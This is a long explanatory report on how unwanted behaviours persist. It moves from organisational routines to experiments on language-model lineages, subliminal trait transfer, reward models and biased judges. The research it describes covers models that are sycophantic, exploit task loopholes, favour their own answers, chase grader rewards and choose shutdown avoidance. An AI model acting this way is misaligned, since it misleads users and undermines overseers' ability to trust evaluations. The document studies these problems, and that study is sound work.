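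Managers who expected a loss moved money only if they felt moderately in control. Managers who expected a gain could also move money if the change seemed especially important and they felt strongly in control. A sense of threat was neither necessary nor sufficient for moving money. When managers expected a loss and felt little control, the money could stay where it was, which could also make the routines more rigid. In Gilbert's account, the routines hardened while the money moved. Separate units still helped, but König and colleagues give a different reason. They argue that such a unit develops its own identity, which gives its members a sense of gain and control.

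FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this study as the only replication of Gilbert's and records the outcome as mixed. The replication illustrates the danger of generalizing from a few selected cases, since a rule that seemed to explain newspapers needed several new conditions to explain bookshops and phone companies. The revised theory has the same weakness because König and colleagues developed it from the cases they studied, so it needs to be tested on other industries.

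The distinction between money and routines seems safer to rely on than either theory of what makes them change. A larger budget for fixing an unwanted behavior doesn't show that the process behind the behavior has changed. An AI company alarmed by bad publicity might pay for ten times as many test conversations and still have the same judge score all of them.

### Housing routines that kept changing

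Feldman spent four years studying routines in the housing department of a large American state university, which housed about 10,000 single students and 4,000 family members. She completed roughly 1,750 hours of observation, participation and conversation, and collected 10,000 emails in the last year. Staff identified five annual routines: budgeting, hiring, training, moving students in and closing the halls for the summer. Most of these changed substantially during the study, although Feldman had expected to explain why routines stay the same.

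One change concerned damage to students' rooms. Staff often inspected the rooms after the students had left and then billed their parents. By most measures this routine worked, because the parents paid. But the building directors were unhappy because the parents paid too easily, often through the father's secretary, and the students never had to take responsibility for the damage. One director began listing the condition of each room when students arrived and reviewing the list with them before they left. Other directors began doing the same in the second year of the study, and all of them were doing it by the end of the fourth.

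In this report's terms, one director introduced a mutation, and the others selected it because it fit their idea of their job. A performance measure such as the share of bills paid would have shown no reason to change.

A university's routine for moving students into its halls kept changing even though its first revision succeeded. Every year 10,000 students arrived at a dozen halls over three days, and traffic jams angered parents and students. A central administrator arranged with the police to make the streets one-way, and each family got 30 minutes to unload. Once traffic was moving, staff noticed that carpet sellers were blocking the entrances, so they found the sellers another site. Then the athletic department scheduled a home football game for the first day of move-in without telling the housing staff, who had to change the move-in date and find activities for students who would now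 arrive well before classes began. Feldman later learned that the athletic director was serving ice cream to the new arrivals.

Feldman describes three ways people respond to the results of a routine. They repair it when it fails to do what they wanted or causes a new problem. They expand it when the results make something new possible. They also strive, improving a routine that already works because it still falls short of their ideals. Repair can end once the routine works again, but expanding and striving have no natural end because each success can raise the standard for the following year.

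She chose annual routines involving many people because she thought these were the least likely to change, which makes the amount of change she found more impressive. But she avoided repetitive batch work because she wanted to study people with some discretion, and discretion makes change easier. She observed mainly from one unit, which welcomed her. The study shows that routines can change continuously from within, but does not estimate how often they do.

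Her findings conflict less with those of Phillips than they first appear to. The building directors dealt with the results of their routines in person every year, cared about those results and could change the routines. A law firm's founder might wait years before considering anyone for partner, and might never connect the outcome with a rule about billed hours. This suggests that an unwanted pattern will last longest when the people who can change a step don't see its results or don't mind them. Neither study tested this directly. If it holds, it would apply to a development pipeline in which one team maintains a grader and another hears the complaints about the released model.

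### When the official procedure changes and the work doesn't

The hiring routine is an example of a routine redesigned from above. The department hired about 350 students a year to live and work in the halls. Applicants used to apply to each hall separately and could receive several offers or several rejections. Almost everyone agreed that this wasted time, so a central administrator designed a new process. Applicants now attended two classes, where existing staff scored them during group exercises. Those who scored high enough interviewed at the halls they preferred, under central rules about interview length and the kinds of questions. The building directors then met to decide who would hire whom, and each successful applicant received one offer.

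The sequence of application, screening, interview and offer stayed the same, but the new staff were much more alike, since all of them had passed the same test of communication, maturity and leadership. The central administrators were pleased and used the opportunity to train specialists in problems such as alcohol abuse and eating disorders. But the building directors wanted mixed teams whose members could reach different kinds of students. Before the change, one team had hired a student known for partying, partly because he would get on with residents whom the rest of the staff found difficult. The new process also didn't save the directors any time, which had been one of its main purposes.

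The new system also changed who found out about problems. Before there were specialists, a building director who heard that a resident might have an eating disorder met with the hall's staff and gave them information and support. Under the new system, a staff member in a similar case went to the specialist, who consulted an outside expert. The building director heard nothing until the end of the year, when the resident refused to move out. Neither approach visibly helped the resident, but under the new one the director also lost the chance to prepare the staff and calm the neighbors, who had become hostile. The people who redesigned the application form had not intended to keep directors uninformed.

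Some building directors began to bypass the official hiring process so that their teams would be less uniform, and actual hiring no longer matched the written procedure. Feldman and Pentland's later distinction between the idea of a routine and its performance fits this well, except that there were now two competing ideas of what hiring was for. The administrators had changed the procedure but not what the directors wanted from it, and the directors had enough freedom to act on their own view.

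Bypassing a procedure can preserve something valuable, as the directors believed it did, or a bad habit that the new procedure was meant to end. The written procedure looks the same in either case, so an administrator who wanted to know whether hiring had changed would have had to look at whom the halls were hiring. In an AI company, staff who distrust a new grader might likewise overrule it by hand or give its scores little weight when choosing between candidate models. To find out whether replacing the grader made a difference, the company would have to compare the models it promoted before and after the replacement, and check how often the final choice agrees with the new scores.

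## Experiments that train each model on the last one's output

Researchers can control exactly what a language model's training data contains, so they can test whether one model's output is enough to pass a trait on to the next. Employees, by contrast, pick up a routine from colleagues, documents and the layout of the workplace all at once.

### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. They used a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, to tell a model (the teacher) that it loved owls. They then asked the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers such as 192, 437, 362, and kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the requested format. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model (the student) on 10,000 of those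 answers. They never gave the student the system prompt, and its new training data contained no words about owls. When the researchers asked for its favorite animal, it often named the owl.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's team found the effect consistently in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but much less consistently in open models.

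*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the task is, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. Training a student to reproduce those numbers pushes its activations in the same direction, which also affects its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift while the teacher was writing, nearly all of the effect disappeared, even though the cat prompt was still there. When they applied the shift without the prompt, students still picked up the preference.

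This would also explain why, in Cloud's experiments, the trait passed through numbers only if the teacher and student were copies of the same base model or closely matched in behavior. Two unrelated models represent "owl" by different directions, so training one on the other's numbers does little to pass on the trait. If a company repeats post-training on the same base, a hidden trait in old outputs could reach the new model, but transfer by this route should be unlikely if the company starts from new random weights.

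Preferences can still pass weakly between different models, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests on Pythia, a family of small open models. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining text in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

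The difference between related and unrelated models mattered less when Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes the text, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. But the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token, including animal names. When the researchers excluded those names from the training signal in one version of the experiment, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Searching the text would not have revealed the preference in either case.

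Traits can also pass through ordinary language. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect called phantom transfer. A teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and rules and a judge remove every answer that seems to refer to the country. A different model trained on the remaining answers can still pick up the preference. Later research found that these answers still contained subtle traces of the preference that people and judges could often identify.

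### The dispute over low-rank training

Most of these experiments on open models used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The LoRA rank sets how many independent directions of change those weights allow. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for owls, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

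Feng and colleagues dispute this. Lower ranks need higher learning rates, meaning larger adjustments at each step of training. Once they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256, with no peak in the middle. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher prompted to love cats. A rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. Students with all their weights trained needed orders of magnitude more data to show the effect. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect in a small Pythia model without LoRA.

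Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA therefore seems too strong. LoRA makes it appear with much less data, but it also occurs without LoRA. The need for more data without LoRA gives large developers only limited reassurance, because they can use datasets far larger than 25,800 examples.

### Ten model generations of numbers

A single round of training can't show how long a trait would last in a series of models. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the step ten times. They began by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer named the owl. This teacher model then wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter kept those containing only digits, spaces and punctuation.

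The first student was a fresh copy of the original Qwen model, fine-tuned on these numbers. It wrote its own continuations, the filter removed any that contained words, and the rest became the training data for another fresh copy. Every student started from the same weights, so the preference could pass from one to the next only through the numbers.

Vo and colleagues ran three such lineages. They gave each model 20 prompts that asked it to choose an animal, took three answers to each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. This produced 180 answers per generation across the three lineages. The original Qwen model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers, and the teachers mentioned one every time. The first-generation students mentioned one in 100 of 180 answers (55.6%), and the tenth-generation students in 38 (21.1%).

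The average loss after the first step follows from these two figures. If each of the nine later steps keeps the same fraction f of the rate before it, then

55.6 × f⁹ = 21.1, so f = (21.1 / 55.6)^(1/9) ≈ 0.898

and each step loses about 10% of what was left. The first step lost 44%, but it also changed the kind of training data from text about owls to numbers, so it isn't comparable with the rest.

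The decline slowed in later generations. On average, each model kept 86% of the previous model's rate between the first and fifth students, and 93% between the fifth and tenth. If each generation instead lost a constant 10% of the previous rate, about 7% of answers would name the owl at the 20th generation and 2.5% at the 30th. A curve that levels off at about 23% fits the data slightly better than one that falls to zero, but with only ten points, each dependent on the one before, Vo and colleagues could not tell whether the preference would eventually disappear.

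These figures come from favorable cases. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in the random seed, which determined the draw of training examples and the starting values of the added weights. All eight named the owl in every test answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The 10% loss describes three chains. The researchers had fixed the seed for one in advance, and chose the other two partly because a high share of their sequences passed. They also followed a teacher that mostly wrote text when asked for numbers. Few of its answers passed the filter, and its first student did not pick up the preference.

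### A trait that is silent but still measurable

Vo and colleagues also looked for the preference in the models' activations. On a separate set of 20 prompts about animals, they measured how each teacher's activations differed from the original Qwen model's, and averaged the differences to get a direction associated with the owl training. They then scored every student by how far its activations had moved from the original model's along that direction. For each lineage, they used the direction from the other two teachers, so a student could not score high just by resembling its own teacher in some irrelevant way.

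The internal score fell much less than the behavior did. In one later layer, the tenth students still scored 57.5% as high as their teachers, although they named the owl in only 21.1% of answers.

The gap was wider with an empty system prompt. All the training had used Qwen's default prompt, which names the model and describes it as a helpful assistant. With the empty prompt, the tenth students never named the owl in 180 answers, but their internal scores were still positive on every test prompt, at about 30% of their usual value. The word count could still detect the preference under the empty prompt, since the teachers named the owl in 75% to 87% of their answers.

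A positive internal score is weak evidence by itself, because the lineage that had failed to pass on the preference also scored above zero under the default prompt. Vo and colleagues took the difference in activations between a tenth student and the original Qwen model, and added it to the original model's activations while it wrote. Under the empty prompt, the original model then named the owl in 19% of its answers, although the students had named it in none. Differences from the failed lineage, and from a lineage that never had an owl-trained teacher, had no such effect at the same strengths.

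The tenth students had therefore kept something that could produce the behavior given the right cue, just as Hodgson's firm keeps its routines overnight. A developer who tests a model under one system prompt and releases it under another could wrongly conclude that a habit is gone. But the internal score would be hard to use as a general check, because calculating it required knowing the trait and having the teachers that carried it.

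### Traits that are visible in the data

Developers usually train on text where a habit is easier to see than in a list of numbers. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They planted seven traits: sycophancy, misalignment, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone, and pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's stock.

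In the first set of experiments, Roe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small number of examples of one trait and had it answer questions about personal dilemmas. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on those answers and repeated the cycle. A judge scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

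The traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, the mystical tone stayed at about the same strength for 20 cycles. With very little data, the results were erratic. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers began with 24 examples and trained each later model on 30 or 40 answers, but it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle when they began with 26 examples.

Most cases of growth also failed to replicate. Roe and colleagues repeated four of them with new random seeds but the same first model. Superstitious optimism grew in none of ten repetitions and sycophancy in five of ten. When they retrained the first model as well, the original growth never recurred.

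A second set of experiments used free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate pretraining on web text. Only 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%, showed amplification. In both settings, amplification usually came with a collapse in writing quality. For example, one model with a high score for superstitious optimism produced little except lucky emojis.

### When the weights carry over

The exception was preference training. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization on pairs of answers. They always marked the latest model's answer as better and the original model's as worse, to represent users who keep preferring the newest release. They then compared two versions of the cycle:

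- In the continual version, each cycle went on training the weights from the previous cycle. Traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings, in some runs until they were extreme. The text often remained readable, though sentences became much shorter.
- In the restarted version, each cycle began again from the original weights, and growth mostly vanished. It occurred under only one combination of settings, with a large dataset and a learning rate that never decreased, and it stopped after the second cycle.

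Comparing the two versions helps separate the effect of inherited weights from that of inherited data. Both versions used the same rule to build preference pairs, and both trained each new model on its predecessor's answers. In the restarted version, those answers were the only link between successive models, yet they were enough to sustain some traits. Each new model had to learn the trait from the beginning, so it ended up about as far from the original model as its predecessor had. Traits grew steadily only in the continual version, where each cycle further changed weights that had already moved.

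The continual and restarted models differed in more than their starting weights. Direct preference optimization penalizes moving away from a reference model, and Roe and colleagues used each cycle's starting weights as the reference, so restarting also moved the reference back to the original model. By the fifth cycle, the continual models' weights had been through five rounds of training and the restarted model's through one. Training a fresh model five times as long on the same pairs would show how much of the growth came from extra training. In both cases, the rule for marking answers favored the trait in every cycle. Without such a rule, carrying the weights over might have done little to strengthen the trait.

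Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. A developer who restarts from the same base model each time should see a trait grow less, but could still pass it on at its existing strength.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Roe and colleagues built a preference for the trait into their experiment, but in practice a scoring method may favor a trait without anyone intending it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. In one, the model writes three answers to each question and trains on the answer to which it gives the highest average log-probability per token. In another, it drafts an answer, revises it and trains on the revision.

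Africa and Mani applied the methods in 602 runs to 108 models with deliberately planted flaws. Some models were sycophantic and would, for example, confirm a user's wrong answer to a math problem. "Emergent misalignment" is broad bad behavior that develops after narrow training, such as training on risky financial advice.

| Planted flaw | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
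| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Exploiting loopholes in a task to get a high score | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Each run covered one round of training, so the study measures only a single step of a lineage. As a control, Africa and Mani had models write one answer per question, choosing the most likely token each time, and trained them on those answers without scoring. This also reduced emergent misalignment and the use of loopholes in most runs, but sycophancy fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Choosing the most confident answer raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and revising a draft raised it by 7.8.

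Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection drive the increase in sycophancy. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The revision method doesn't choose among answers, and the difference from the control was statistically significant for only one method, which keeps an answer if it matches the model's answer in another format. They also tried choosing answers with a separate, publicly available reward model, which is closer to what developers do. That too increased sycophancy while reducing the other two flaws.

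The researchers suggest that sycophancy survives because it is uniform. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while attempts to exploit loopholes varied widely. A method that rewards agreement between answers would tend to favor uniform behavior, whether good or bad.

The effect also depended on the model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in a Llama base model with 8 billion parameters, but hardly changed in the version that Meta had already trained as an assistant. In models with 70 billion parameters, consistency training removed emergent misalignment entirely but increased the use of loopholes. Africa and Mani ran each of those larger tests only once, so the reversal may not replicate. They had planned to include subliminal learning as a fifth flaw, but dropped it because they couldn't produce it reliably across models and datasets.

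### Learning from public text about AI

Even if a developer discarded every answer its old models wrote, a new model could still learn their behavior from web text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether a model's behavior depends on what its pretraining text says about AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

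The models chose between two options in each of 4,174 short scenarios, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
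| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is the most striking result, and results on the textbook scenarios suggest that the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The filtered model is more useful for explaining unwanted behavior. Removing discussion of AI from the training data lowered the misalignment score by 14 points on one set of scenarios and 18 on the other, so ordinary web text seems to contribute to the behavior. Adding bad examples had much less effect, perhaps because web text already contains many. All these comparisons rest on one training run per kind of text because each run was very expensive.

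The difference persisted after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt encouraging good behavior, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AI systems they read about.

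OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test closer to commercial practice. The company started with a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good behavior and another on 230,000 about bad behavior. A third copy got neither set. All three then went through reasoning post-training, which rewarded correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding but included no safety training.

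On Tice's own scenarios, the three models came out in the expected order, though with smaller differences. When the models acted as agents, such as on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores didn't differ significantly. On more realistic conversations, the two models trained on the documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On one of the conversation tests, the model trained on documents about bad behavior did better than the one trained on documents about good behavior. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behavior later.

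Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents and added them after pretraining, while Tice's main experiment used roughly 5.5 billion throughout pretraining. But Tice and colleagues also got large effects from about 500 million tokens added late, so amount and timing are probably not the whole explanation. OpenAI's reasoning training and more realistic tests are more likely explanations. Tice's result is good evidence that public text can influence how a model answers questions about AI behavior, but it is much less certain that such text influences what a commercial model does in use.

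### How the results fit together

In Vo's study the owl preference fell by about 10% at each step, while some of Roe's traits held steady for 20 cycles. The training data probably explains much of this difference. Vo's filter removed every visible sign of the preference, so each student had to pick it up from faint patterns in the numbers, whereas Roe's models trained on answers that displayed the trait openly. The studies also used different measures. Vo and colleagues counted how often a preference appeared, while Roe's judge scored how strong a trait was.

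In both studies, copying alone usually kept a trait at its existing level or weakened it. Traits grew reliably only when training repeatedly favored them and the weights carried over. The increase in sycophancy under consistency training suggests that a scoring method can favor a trait by accident. Even a small preference could make a trait spread. In the earlier arithmetic of selection and copying, a rare habit that loses 10% per step fades under a neutral grader, but it would spread if all the training data passed through a grader that chose the habit in more than about 56% of pairs where only one response showed it.

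The experiments are far smaller than commercial training. Vo studied one harmless preference in lineages of one 7-billion-parameter model, and trained only a small set of added weights. Roe and colleagues often used fewer than a thousand examples per cycle, with 12 test questions for each trait. OpenAI's test came closest to a commercial pipeline, but it followed a single model through training rather than a series of successors. OpenAI seems to have pretrained GPT-6 Astra from new random weights, but the researchers did not pretrain each successor this way in any of these lineages.

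Commercial models also learn from several predecessors at once, along with human text and other companies' output. If only one predecessor had a habit, the others might dilute it, but they could reinforce it if they had all learned it from the same older model. Vo and colleagues raise this possibility, but every student in their chains had only one teacher.

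## Experiments on the graders and tests that score models

In the lineage experiments, traits grew reliably only when training kept favoring them. Few developers would favor an unwanted trait on purpose, but their graders and tests may favor one by accident. If that bias is strong enough, it could bring the behavior back in any model developed with them, even one with new weights and clean training data.

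### Reward models have ancestors

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which they train to output a score instead of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested how much the scores still depend on that starting model. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. This produced a complete ranking of one-word answers, including ones a chatbot would hardly ever write.

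The researchers tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the rest on Google's Gemma, on 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing. They used word lists that psychologists had validated to compare how the models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

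Reward models from different developers can differ for many reasons, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but persisted from about a third of the way through. In tests with different amounts of data, the two became close at roughly 100,000 pairs, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from both. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already show the same difference in the probabilities they assign to these words, so it seems to come from pretraining.

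These results cover only one-word answers, and the researchers used LoRA. Training all the weights might close the gap with less data. Two reward models from another team still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and may also preserve its leanings.

A grader is therefore a descendant of some model. Suppose a developer trains a new chatbot from random weights but scores it with a reward model built on a base from three generations ago. The chatbot contains none of the old weights, but the old base still influences which of its answers score well. Retraining the reward model on fresh human choices may not remove this influence if the developer starts from the same base. Under the four-run test, the resulting habit would be attributed to the procedure, even though it began in a model's pretraining.

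### Judges that favor familiar text

Models prompted to act as judges also descend from earlier models, and they tend to prefer text like their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one.

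A model might rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. To allow for this, Ansari and colleagues took the average rank an answer received from the other seven judges and subtracted the rank it received from the model that wrote it. For example, an answer ranked 4.7 on average by the others and 3.5 by its own model shows a bias of 1.2 places. The bias averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favored their own answers. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was about half as large. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, so they seem to respond mainly to the text.

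Shared errors may explain some of this favoritism. A model that mistakes an unsafe dose for a safe one will recommend it when writing answers and approve it when judging them, and comparing ranks can't separate this effect from a preference for familiar phrasing. Either way, the judge approves the kinds of answers that related models tend to produce.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used tasks that a program can check, so they could compare each judge model's verdicts with the correct ones. On coding problems, eight of twelve judges were significantly more likely to overlook a failed test when they had written the code. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. A strong model's failures may be harder for any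 judge to spot, which would inflate that ratio, but Pombal and colleagues say the preference remains after they control for difficulty.

The effect was much smaller on simple instructions such as avoiding commas, and was significant for only two judges. On HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, though four judges graded their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models. A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced but did not eliminate the bias on the instruction tasks.

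A developer could forbid models from judging their own answers and still use a judge from the same model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four open model families, none of which scored its own answers. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer gave it 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did, with an average difference of 6.7 points.

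To measure how much a judge favors its own model family, Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed the judge. They found a lift of 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, would have been misleading because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. It made Qwen's judge look heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi's look neutral.

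Judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token that they gave other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, which suggests but does not prove that judges favor text they would have been likely to write. When a judge is related to the model that wrote the training data, researchers call the same problem preference leakage.

A lift of 6.7 points could be enough to sustain a habit, because it would raise a 50% chance to 56.7%. That is just above the roughly 56% at which a slowly fading habit starts to spread in the earlier arithmetic. But Awuni and colleagues measured support for whole answers, and any single habit may account for little of it. Their judges were also unreliable, changing their verdict in 55% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

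### Human choices that reward agreement

Human graders have biases, including a preference for agreement, which researchers have studied since at least 2023. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes an analysis of human preference data in which each pair of responses had 23 labeled features. A simple statistical model used these features to predict which response people had chosen. It was right about 71% of the time on new pairs, nearly as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Other things being equal, people tended to choose the response that matched the user's beliefs.

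*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this finding with an analysis of three preference datasets, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Rewarding agreement with a correct statement is not a mistake, so preference data may teach flattery only in certain subjects or under certain instructions to raters.

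Even a slight preference can have a large effect on a trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that training increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores d points more than every correcting one. Training with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model then has this effect at its optimum:

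new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(d/β)

Suppose d is 0.1, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer the agreeing answer in 52.5% of pairs. If the starting model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, training raises that to 54% when β is 0.1 and to 76% when β is 0.05. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7% and 6.9%, respectively, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. A developer could therefore get very different amounts of flattery from the same reward model by changing the penalty or the starting model.

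The formula describes ideal training, and real scores vary within each group of answers. A few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if they score lower on average as a group. Shapira and colleagues also ran computational experiments, in which reward differences were common and shifted behavior in every configuration they considered.

### Which biases reach a trained model

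Christian and colleagues, Ansari and colleagues, Pombal and colleagues, and Awuni and colleagues found bias in graders, but none of them trained a chatbot on the biased scores. Other researchers have done so, and their results suggest that some biases pass from grader to chatbot much more easily than others.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) changed only the reward model. A typical reward model ends with a weighted sum of internal features, and they adjusted those weights so that the score depended less on traits such as length, confidence and sycophancy. They then trained each of two chatbots twice, once with the original reward model and once with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the resulting models on 100 test prompts.

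| Chatbot | Reward model | Mean length in words | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The original reward model made both chatbots wordier, although they come from different families and the reward model was built on a third, Mistral. This is the clearest evidence here that a scoring rule can produce the same habit in unrelated models. The sycophancy scores moved in the same direction, but they are less convincing because they were low throughout and there were so few prompts. The measurements also depend on one judge, which could have its own biases.

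Much of a reward model's bias can fail to reach the model trained with it. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers planted a preference in a reward model for a particular kind of answer whenever the source document contained a trigger. Only about 17% to 23% of the planted signal appeared in the model they trained with that reward model. The paper attributes the loss to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If so, a weaker penalty or longer training would transfer more of the bias.

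A judge's hidden preferences are passed on even less reliably. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual subliminal learning experiment by having an unbiased Qwen model write number sequences and a copy prompted to love an animal, such as cats, decide which were better and worse. Training on these choices increased the first model's preference for the animal, and training with the labels swapped reduced it. In some cases the effect grew in a second round. However, the scoring was unusually sensitive because it compared how probable each sequence was with and without the animal prompt, which removes nearly everything else a judge would respond to.

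In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), student models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the reward was how probable a judge model found each list. Each judge preferred a particular animal, and every student had a twin trained under a judge that preferred a different one. Students shifted reliably toward their judge's animal in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge and material. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal that students named rarely changed. The shift disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed.

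The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model. This fits the earlier finding that hidden preferences pass best between copies of the same model, and it suggests that they transfer only if the judge is closely related to the model being trained. But any model can write a longer answer and any grader can reward it, so a bias toward a visible trait like wordiness can affect whatever model a developer trains next.

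Besides learning a grader's particular preferences, a trained model may learn the more general behavior of doing whatever it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied successive versions of an OpenAI model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents reporting that graders reward one coding style while OpenAI's leaders want another, and a second copy on documents reporting the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes graders reward, the model is following its beliefs about the grader.

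This tendency increased over the run, while the influence of other authorities stayed fairly constant. In two honesty tests, a late version's behavior also depended much more on which answer it believed the grader rewarded. Such a model might resume an old habit after training had removed it, simply because it had read that graders like it. Højmark and colleagues haven't shown this happening in a released model.

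### Tests that reward guessing

A test's scoring rules can favor a behavior even without a judge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that most benchmarks encourage models to guess. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

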